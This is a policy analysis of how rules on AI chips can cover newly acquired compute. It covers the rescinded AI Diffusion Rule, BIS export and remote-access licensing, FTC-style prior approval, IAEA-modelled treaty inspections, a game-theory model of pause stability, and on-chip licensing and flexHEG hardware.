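A limit can also be a share of everything a company holds. The best example is the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The rule was meant to require a licence for exporting advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could also get a standing authorisation as a "universal validated end user", which would let them build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for every shipment.

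In return, the company had to accept limits on where it put its chips. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy in a database of AI laws, it could install:

- no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the listed countries;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the list;
- no more than 50% outside the United States, if it was an American company.

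A law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), gives the same percentages.

The 7% limit allows a company to install up to 7% of its equivalent chips in a single unlisted country. A company with 100,000 chips may install 7,000 there, and one with 250,000 may install 17,500. Each purchase changes the company's total, so nobody has to amend the rule as the company grows.

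In the rule, N included only chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities", so a company couldn't stay within the limit by putting chips in a subsidiary's name. The example developer and its subsidiary own 220,000 of the 250,000 chips, so the allowance would be 15,400. The 30,000 it rents would count towards the cloud provider's total. For developers that rent nearly everything, the limits would mostly have applied to their cloud providers. This gap is smaller than it sounds because those providers own so much of the world's compute.

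The company would also have had to report twice a year on the chips at each site, including its parents' and subsidiaries' chips. The reports would have covered chips bought but not yet installed, as well as losses, failures and resales. BIS could have inspected records on site, and it wanted 180 days' notice before a company received chips at a new data centre. These duties come close to the reporting and inspection duty in the running example, and they would have applied to new chips automatically.

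#### What a percentage can miss

A percentage limits how a company distributes its chips but not how many it has. After a year of growth, the same 7% would allow the example developer a far more capable cluster. Its limit would rise from 7,000 chips to 17,500, more than the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 405B. The Diffusion Rule partly addressed this by separately forbidding validated companies to train the most advanced closed models outside the listed countries without permission. Hogan Lovells gives the threshold as 10^26 operations.

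The share of a company's chips in one country can also rise without any new installation. If the example developer had 17,500 chips in one unlisted country and then retired 100,000 chips elsewhere, those 17,500 would become 11.7% of its fleet. Under the rule, the company could not "transfer or install" more than 7%, so it is unclear whether this would have been a breach. BIS avoided this problem for the 50% limit on American companies by measuring the share on the reporting dates. Drafters should do the same for any ratio and allow time to correct an accidental excess.

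The alternative is to write the expected growth into a schedule. The Diffusion Rule did this for "national" validated end users, a status open to companies outside the allied group. According to AGORA, each company's allowance in each country rose from 633 million in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. That is a rise from about 40,000 H100s to about 320,000. The allowance tripled in the first year and grew about 2.7-fold in the second, which is close to recent growth in the world's compute. But the schedule stopped rising in 2027, so BIS would have had to revise it or let the limit tighten.

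#### Eighteen months on the books

None of these limits is in force. The Diffusion Rule would have required compliance from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding it. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. The new rule confirms that BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal also abolished the validated end-user programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's briefing, so the percentages no longer apply.

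Companies faced legal uncertainty during the eighteen months in between. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted a Semiconductor Industry Association official who complained that some companies had been told they could still use exceptions created by a rule that BIS planned to rescind. After a later ruling by the congressional watchdog GAO, the law firm Pillsbury warned that companies might face legal risk for exports they had made in reliance on the announcement, and the government has five years to bring a case.

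### Conditions on each export

Export licensing doesn't need a growth formula, because each new shipment requires a licence. In the contract and lien examples, the developer could take delivery of new chips and put off the paperwork. Here the exporter can't lawfully ship until it has the licence, so delay hurts the companies rather than the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how many conditions a licence can carry. Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to send certain advanced chips to China or Macau. It now considers them case by case, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists what an exporter has to do, including:

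- have an independent American laboratory test the chips' performance;
- show that there is enough supply for American customers;
- submit the customer's procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users;
- identify remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, with their addresses and owners;
- describe the security of the site where the chips will go.

The exporter also has to certify that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is less than 50% of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. This is another ratio, but the ceiling rises with the exporter's domestic sales rather than with a developer's fleet. If an exporter's American shipments rose from 100,000 chips to 250,000, its ceiling for China and Macau would rise from just under 50,000 to just under 125,000.

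None of these conditions requires reports of large training runs. BIS could perhaps add such a condition, since it already asks who will use the chips and how the customer controls access. It would have to tie the condition to national security or foreign policy, the purposes for which Congress gave it these powers.

#### Subsidiaries that nobody has listed

Export rules can also cover new affiliates automatically. Since November 2023, BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever the chips are going. If such a company sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia next year, the rule will cover it from its first day, without BIS having to find it and add it to a list.

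A rule like this works only if sellers know it still applies. After the government said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries may have bought chips without licences. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that one source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold this way. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along, but it did not tell data centres to stop using affected chips they already had.

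#### When a chip's use changes after delivery

The November 2026 rule goes further and covers some chips long after their export. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

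A data centre in Japan might buy 20,000 chips for local customers and later rent 500 of them to a company whose parent is in Beijing. Those 500 chips total about 8 million TPP, so this rule wouldn't require a licence. If the company then rented 300 more at a linked site, its total would reach 12.8 million TPP and the rule would apply. No chip would have moved or changed owner, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" of the chip within the country, and the law already requires licences for transfers.

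The licence requirement binds whoever has the chips, "regardless of whether the person possessing the item was party to the original transaction" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Export controls continue through later sales and leases, which chip makers have found hard to achieve with sales terms and patents. The rule adds up access across data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several buildings.

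Data centres already above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may face restrictions on future exports. This penalty is useful against a company that is still growing, because it will want more chips next year.

A similar rule could require a licence when somebody uses an exported chip for a large training run without reporting it. But BIS may already have stretched its powers with the existing rule. It had previously advised that export rules didn't apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider wasn't exporting anything to the customer. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A data centre that challenged the rule would therefore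 have a reasonable argument, at least against the parts that cover services rather than shipments.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. If the example developer built a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier would report each delivery, so the US government would have a record of the new chips from someone other than the developer. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

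#### Bills in the 2026 defence package

Congress may soon add to these rules. Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). None had become law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, to prevent secret diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). That version gave Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and covered any relevant chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip exported before the deadline could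 therefore become covered when its owner sells it.

The delay would still leave many chips uncovered. If the stock of chips abroad grows 2.5-fold in the year before the requirement starts, 60% of those not covered on the first day will have arrived during that year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for, instead of random ones. Audits are one of about four options in the text, and Commerce could choose another. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection about timing is sensible, because announcing the date of an audit gives the site time to borrow or hide chips.

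The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, which might settle some of the doubt about BIS's authority. The third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final package.

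As Eastland describes them, none of the three bills would create a register of chips inside the United States, so an American developer that bought 150,000 chips for a site in Texas would not have to declare the purchase.

### Asking permission before each acquisition

Merger law offers a stricter model. In an ordinary American merger review, the companies notify the government of a large deal, and the government has to go to court to block it. But when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settles a case, its order sometimes requires the company to get the FTC's approval before it buys anything else in the same market. In 2021, for example, the dialysis company DaVita agreed to get approval before buying any more dialysis clinics in Utah over the next ten years. The order didn't need to name those clinics, some of which might not have existed yet.

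A compute order could bar a developer from buying, leasing or reserving more than 25,000 chips in one transaction without a regulator's approval. In the running example, that would cover the cash purchase, the loan purchase and the cloud rental, together 120,000 of the 150,000 new chips. The merger and the subsidiary's purchase would fall below the threshold. The developer could also split a large purchase into batches of 24,000, so the threshold should apply to the combined transactions of the developer and its affiliates over a year.

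The regulator could then set conditions before the developer had the chips. It might ask a cloud provider to agree to inspections, or a lender to promise that it would sell any chips it seized only to companies that accept the same duties. A contract with the developer does not bind the provider or the lender, but both would have good reason to agree, since the deal could not go ahead otherwise.

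A three-month review of each large order would slow a developer considerably, because a fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year expands by about a quarter every three months. Reviewing each transaction also fits poorly with cloud contracts, which let customers add capacity at short notice. The FTC's orders apply only to companies that have settled or lost a case, and a similar limit might make sense here. A regulator could require prior approval only for purchases by developers that had failed to declare chips, while everyone else reported purchases after making them.

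### How much breadth is worth paying for

The table applies each kind of rule to the 150,000 chips that the example developer gained in a year.

| Trigger | New chips covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10^26 operations | Any that the developer uses in the run | In force in California; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Acquiring a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | 60,000, if the cash purchase forms one cluster | Order revoked; proposed rule never finished |
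| Share of total owned compute | 120,000 | Rescinded without ever being enforced |
| Export licence | Those sent abroad, where the rules require a licence | In force |
| Approval for orders above 25,000 chips | 120,000 | No such order for compute |

Broad coverage imposes little burden when a rule applies to few companies. A training run of 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of chips for months, so any company that can afford one can also afford to report it. The remote-access rule starts at 750 chips, which would cost about $25 million at $33,000 each. Many ordinary data centres are that large, and each must now check who ultimately owns its customers. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low, and note that under the Diffusion Rule companies could export more than twice as much without a licence because it counted as a small order. A threshold nearer 10,000 chips for reporting frontier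 training would probably miss little and spare most data centres the work.

Confidentiality is harder to protect under export rules than under the training laws. California lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. But under the remote-access rule, a supplier has to ask a foreign data centre about its customers, and if the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. A cloud company may therefore have to disclose its customers to a chip maker that may also supply its competitors. It would be better for the data centre to report to the government, which could then tell the supplier only whether it may ship.

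The risk of repeal depends on who made the rule. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, because a new president could revoke it with a signature. Agencies can abandon their own rules, although BIS took eighteen months to do so formally. Statutes usually last longer, but companies can lobby against them before they pass. According to Eastland, Nvidia led a campaign in 2025 that removed an earlier chip bill from the defence package. Congress could also override the state laws in California and New York.

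A carefully drafted contract can preserve a duty even after the regulation it is based on is rescinded. Suppose a developer had promised in early 2025 to report "all chips that the AI Diffusion Rule requires it to report". Once BIS rescinded the rule, the developer could argue that it had nothing left to report. If the contract had instead copied out the rule's definition of covered chips and its reporting dates, the developer would still owe a report every February and August.

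## How could an international agreement take in newly made chips?

An international agreement could take in newly made chips by covering every AI chip in the member countries and putting inspectors where companies make the chips. It would bind states, which would then have to make the companies in their territory comply, so it would apply whether a developer bought, rented or inherited its chips. No such agreement exists for compute, but nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with both fixed lists and general rules for what an agreement covers.

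### Two designs for nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Under the older design, from a 1960s IAEA document called INFCIRC/66, a country and the IAEA agree on particular facilities, equipment and material to check. A reactor the country builds later stays outside the agreement unless the country adds it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), still have agreements of this kind. India decides which of its future reactors are civilian and therefore come under its agreement.

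Even this design covers some property that comes into existence later. If a listed reactor produces plutonium, the safeguards apply to the plutonium too, much as a lender's claim on collateral can extend to its proceeds.

The newer design, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. Under it, NPT members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether in their territory or under their control elsewhere. If a country imports uranium next year, the agreement covers it without an amendment. The country has to report the import, but the uranium is covered even if the report is late.

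A general rule can still miss undeclared items. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material.

### When a country has to declare a new site

A general duty also needs a deadline. Code 3.1, one of the technical rules attached to each safeguards agreement, sets the date by which a country must hand over the design of a new nuclear facility. The 1976 version normally let the country wait until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so it could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. Under modified Code 3.1, which the IAEA's board adopted in 1992, a country provides preliminary design information as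 soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, and adds detail as the design develops.

Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003, a few months after an opposition group revealed the enrichment plant it was building at Natanz. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran said it was suspending the change and going back to the 1976 version. The IAEA replied that Iran couldn't do this alone, because its safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree to such changes and has no procedure for suspending them.

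In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Fordow. Iran said the project dated from the second half of 2007, which made the declaration about two years late under the modified rule, though Iran considered it early. Iran agreed to apply the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA gave the same answer as before. The IAEA had the better legal argument both times, but it still didn't get the information about Fordow when it was due.

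A compute agreement could require a country to declare a new data centre when somebody decides to build it. But if a company can fit out an existing building in four months, that rule would give only four months' notice. The timing matters because a fleet of chips that grows 2.5-fold a year expands by about 57% in 180 days. The safest wording would require notice at the decision to build, and in any case at least 180 days before the first chips arrive. It should also state that no country can suspend the rule on its own.

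### Following new chips from the factory

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring. The numbers in the draft are their best guesses.

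| Subject | Threshold or deadline |
|---|---|
| Training run that needs no approval | Up to 10^22 operations |
| Training run that needs approval and monitoring | 10^22 to 10^24 operations |
| Banned training run | Above 10^24 operations |
| Banned further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 operations |
| Cluster that must be in a declared site | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
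| Declaring and consolidating existing clusters | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |
| Updating the register of clusters | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Notice before leaving the agreement | 12 months |

For new chips, monitoring would begin in the factory. Inspectors would watch the production of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), then follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation in a declared cluster. If the technical body couldn't monitor a factory, that factory would have to stop making AI chips. This is the draft's most useful rule for future compute, because a new factory could not lawfully make AI chips until it was monitored, so its chips would come under the agreement from the start.

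Scher and colleagues think an agreement could feasibly take in newly made chips because so few companies are involved in making them. They put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. China's own supply chain is a partial exception. Diplomacy is harder because TSMC is based in Taiwan, which many governments don't recognise as a state. But Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

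The technical body would have to approve every transfer. It would presume that chip sales between members were acceptable and that sales to non-members were not. Each sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave. The council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

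If the example developer kept all its chips in member countries, these rules would cover all 150,000 new chips, including those that its subsidiary and cloud provider own. The draft is weaker on advance notice. Its article on consolidating chips requires 14 days' notice of a transfer but sets no deadline for declaring plans for a new data centre, so it has no equivalent of modified Code 3.1.

### Finding the chips that already exist

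Within 120 days, each country would have to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared sites where necessary, and register their locations, serial numbers and connections. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count as such a cluster. Splitting up a cluster to avoid the rule would be a breach, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Large data centres could usually stay where they were.

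Scher and colleagues include existing chips because, as Barnett also argues, leaving even a small share untracked could be dangerous. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days. A cluster large enough to break the agreement's main limit could therefore go undetected.

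They also consider a staged version, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give governments more time to hide the smaller sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Registering the chips would not be enough, because a large cluster could break the training limit very quickly. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the example developer's 250,000 chips could in theory reach 10^24 operations in under three hours. Its subsidiary's 20,000 chips could do it in about 35 hours, so monthly inspections would probably miss either run.

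The draft therefore requires continuous checks at declared sites. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Another option is to slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.

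Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to agree by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The draft partly makes up for the weakness by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting each run its own intelligence effort.

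### Making chip imports conditional

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less intrusive option, the Secure Chips Agreement. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for advanced AI and check whether countries followed them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. This rule is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield would start with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records, random audits and features on the chips.

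An agreement could handle new chips much as an export licence does, by requiring a country to be in good standing each time it wants more. Growth in other countries' fleets strengthens the threat of losing access, since a country that is cut off falls behind as quickly as a fixed list of chips goes out of date. Belfield argues that countries can't easily avoid this by stockpiling, because chips become outdated so quickly.

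That is a good argument if the aim is to keep a country away from the frontier, but it is weaker if the aim is to enforce a fixed limit such as 10^24 operations, because a country can still exceed that limit with old chips. A country that lost its right to import would also keep the chips it had, whereas the draft treaty would already have brought them under inspection.

The two proposals also differ over China. The draft treaty depends on Chinese participation, while Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely. His agreement needs only a small group of active members, since the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He accepts that the agreement could encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the divide between countries that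 control the chips and those that must qualify for them.

### Why more chips leave less time to respond

Even an agreement that covers every new chip may become less stable as the chips accumulate. A country that has declared all its chips can still start using them for a secret project. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower, with these assumptions:

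- The follower is six months behind the leader.
- Both stop improving their AI, so the gap in capability stays the same, but their compute doubles every six months.
- Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research.
- If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months.

Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes.

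If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has the same gap to close but four times the compute, so it catches up in 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover the breach and respond, so it needs better monitoring as the pause goes on.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for that monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes work. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would detect a secret project, and w the number of months available to respond. Cheating doesn't pay if:

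m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, it will accept monitoring only if m is at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Would both countries pay for it? |
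|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

In the model, voluntary cooperation is viable until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If the countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and stays viable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without that commitment, extends the limit to month 31.8. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

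Gan chose the model's payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, and describes the three dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates change a good deal with the inputs. If the leader takes two months to restart its own programme, the 18.9 months become 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the baseline agreement never works. "Working" is also a modest standard, because a country that is indifferent between cheating and complying would succeed 68% of the time if it cheated.

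In the model, the response time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. This strengthens the case for the draft treaty's optional cap on chip production, even if inspectors track every chip. However, a cap would leave less compute for the uses that the treaty allows. The model has compute doubling every six months, which is faster than the world's total compute has grown recently. Slower growth would give a real agreement more time.

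### What could erode control over chips

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, thinks control over chips could weaken in several ways, for example if chip production spreads to more countries or if someone invents a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. He thinks a new manufacturing method is unlikely in the near term. To keep production concentrated, he would allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept later inspections.

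Better algorithms could weaken the agreement even if inspectors tracked every new chip. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, about five chips could do after one year what 16 can do today, and one chip would be more than enough after three years. At the highest rate, one chip would be enough within the first year. The agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Those restrictions may be harder to enforce than the rules on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary equipment could break them.

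Owners could also evade the register by splitting a training run across small sites. About 63 clusters of 16 chips have the same capacity as one cluster of 1,000, and owners would not have to declare any of them. The draft forbids linking them this way, but inspectors would not be at the sites to detect it.

If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the agreement started, governments would have to control small clusters running existing models as well as large ones training new models. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. A country also could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of the dangerous model.

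He considers continued algorithmic progress and the creation of such a model almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips and chip factories difficult to reverse. He is more hopeful about governments that refuse inspections, because they can change their minds. Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he advises governments to start tracking chips early.

### Countries that refuse, hold back or leave

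Non-members are a gap in the agreement. The draft would bar members from selling them AI chips, which gives them a reason to join, although they could still rent monitored chips. This would do little to stop a country that made its own chips or already had a large stock. Members could impose sanctions on such a country and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centres. The threat of war might deter some governments, but it would also make the agreement much more dangerous to enforce.

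Countries that intend to join may stockpile chips first. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could do this to keep some unmonitored capacity. Long public negotiations would therefore make existing chips harder to find, unless the countries began recording chip deliveries during the talks.

Military sites are even harder to cover. The nuclear model is of limited help because INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement, applies to peaceful activities and lets a country withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine fuel. Scher and colleagues would include military data centres but give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated checks. Governments may refuse even that. A possible compromise would be to count the chips going into military sites without monitoring how they are used. Rivals would then at least know how many chips were exempt,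 though 20,000 would still be more than enough for a banned training run.

A member could also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This goes further than most arms treaties, but a country determined to leave might refuse. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. The drafters mention stronger options, such as giving the United States and China off switches for each other's clusters and placing important data centres in third countries. Governments would have to agree to these measures before they wanted to leave.

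Governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Barnett still thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections today, though he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The drafters suggest starting with limited declarations about chips, moving on to yearly confidential reports on data centres and their capacity, and only later adding binding limits. Factory monitoring could sensibly come early in that sequence, because it involves few sites and every month without it adds more chips that inspectors would later have to find.

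## Can the hardware itself apply the rules to each new chip?

Hardware can apply a rule to each new chip if the manufacturer builds in the mechanism before sale. The rule then applies to whoever has the chip, which neither a contract nor a lien can guarantee. But the most capable designs still need years of development, and the tools Nvidia ships in 2026 mainly report on chips their owners have enrolled.

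### Why it matters who installs the mechanism

Suppose Nvidia builds a mechanism into all 150,000 chips that the example developer acquires in a year. The chips then have the mechanism from the start, however the developer acquires them. If the developer instead installs monitoring software itself, it has to do so for every batch and can leave one out.

However, factory installation takes much longer to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses how ready 20 mechanisms are for use, cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to become widespread enough. Developers will keep buying ordinary chips in the meantime. If the example developer's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 395,000 chips without these mechanisms after 18 months, or 3.9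 million after four years. Starting with software on today's chips therefore makes sense, even though customers can evade it more easily.

### Licences that run out

With offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless its owner keeps giving it fresh licences. Researchers have proposed several versions, and a typical one would work like this:

1. The factory gives the chip a secret key that identifies it. It also stores the licensing authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
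2. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends this to the authority with a request for a licence.
3. The authority signs a licence that contains the random number and allows a set amount of work. The owner can't use the licence twice or on another chip, because the number would not match.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the work to its allowance.
5. A meter subtracts each computation from the allowance.
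6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

The owner can deliver the licence by any route, so the chip doesn't have to be online. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, licensing would also force owners to keep their chips updated, which would let the maker fix security flaws.

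Designs differ in what happens at zero. In a RAND version that Ansari summarises, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A design by the researcher James Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling logic that the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them to get a working chip.

The meter cannot detect whether the developer has filed its reports or admitted an inspector. The authority can check, and it could renew licences only for owners that had done so. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call renewable licences the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. An owner controls which messages reach its chips, so it could block an order to stop, but it cannot forge the licence the chips need to keep running.

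The size of each licence affects how much computing a developer can still do after the authority stops renewing. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. If renewals stopped, the example developer's 250,000 chips would have half a licence left on average, enough to perform 1.25 × 10^26 operations in total, which is above the threshold in California's law. Licences a quarter of that size would last about a week and reduce the remainder to about 3 × 10^25. But they would leave less time to fix a fault at the authority before compliant owners' chips stopped.

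Requiring a licence for all chip use burdens a hospital as much as an AI developer. The authority could instead require one only for large training runs, but a simple meter on one chip can't detect whether that chip is part of a large run. The hardware would need to combine information from many chips.

### A processor that checks the chip's work

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could apply the rules to each new chip, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. Several AI chips could share one enclosure and guarantee processor.

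If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign claims about its work. The designers keep this circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Ansari says the response includes tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip, but these are optional in the original proposal.

Guarantee processors in different devices can send each other encrypted and signed messages. Each processor attaches a "receipt" to its results that records how much computation produced them, and the next device adds its own. Each chip may contribute only a tiny share of a large run, but the receipts add up to the total. The developer could then prove that a model took less than a stated amount of computation without revealing the exact figure.

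Receipts can also help show that something didn't happen. The owner accounts for every workload and all idle time on a set of chips, and shows that the total matches the chips' capacity. If none of the workloads belonged to a large training run, those chips cannot have taken part in one.

The owner can use the guarantee processor only to verify such claims, or it can be configured to enforce rules. A rule might block any training run above 10^26 operations unless the developer has a licence for it. An institute could issue that licence once the developer reports the run, which would make the example developer's reporting duty a condition for training.

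The rules can change after the chip is sold. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and blocking the chip if the owner doesn't install it. A rule written in 2030 could therefore reach every working flexHEG device within about three months, including those the developer bought in 2028. The interval would be adjustable.

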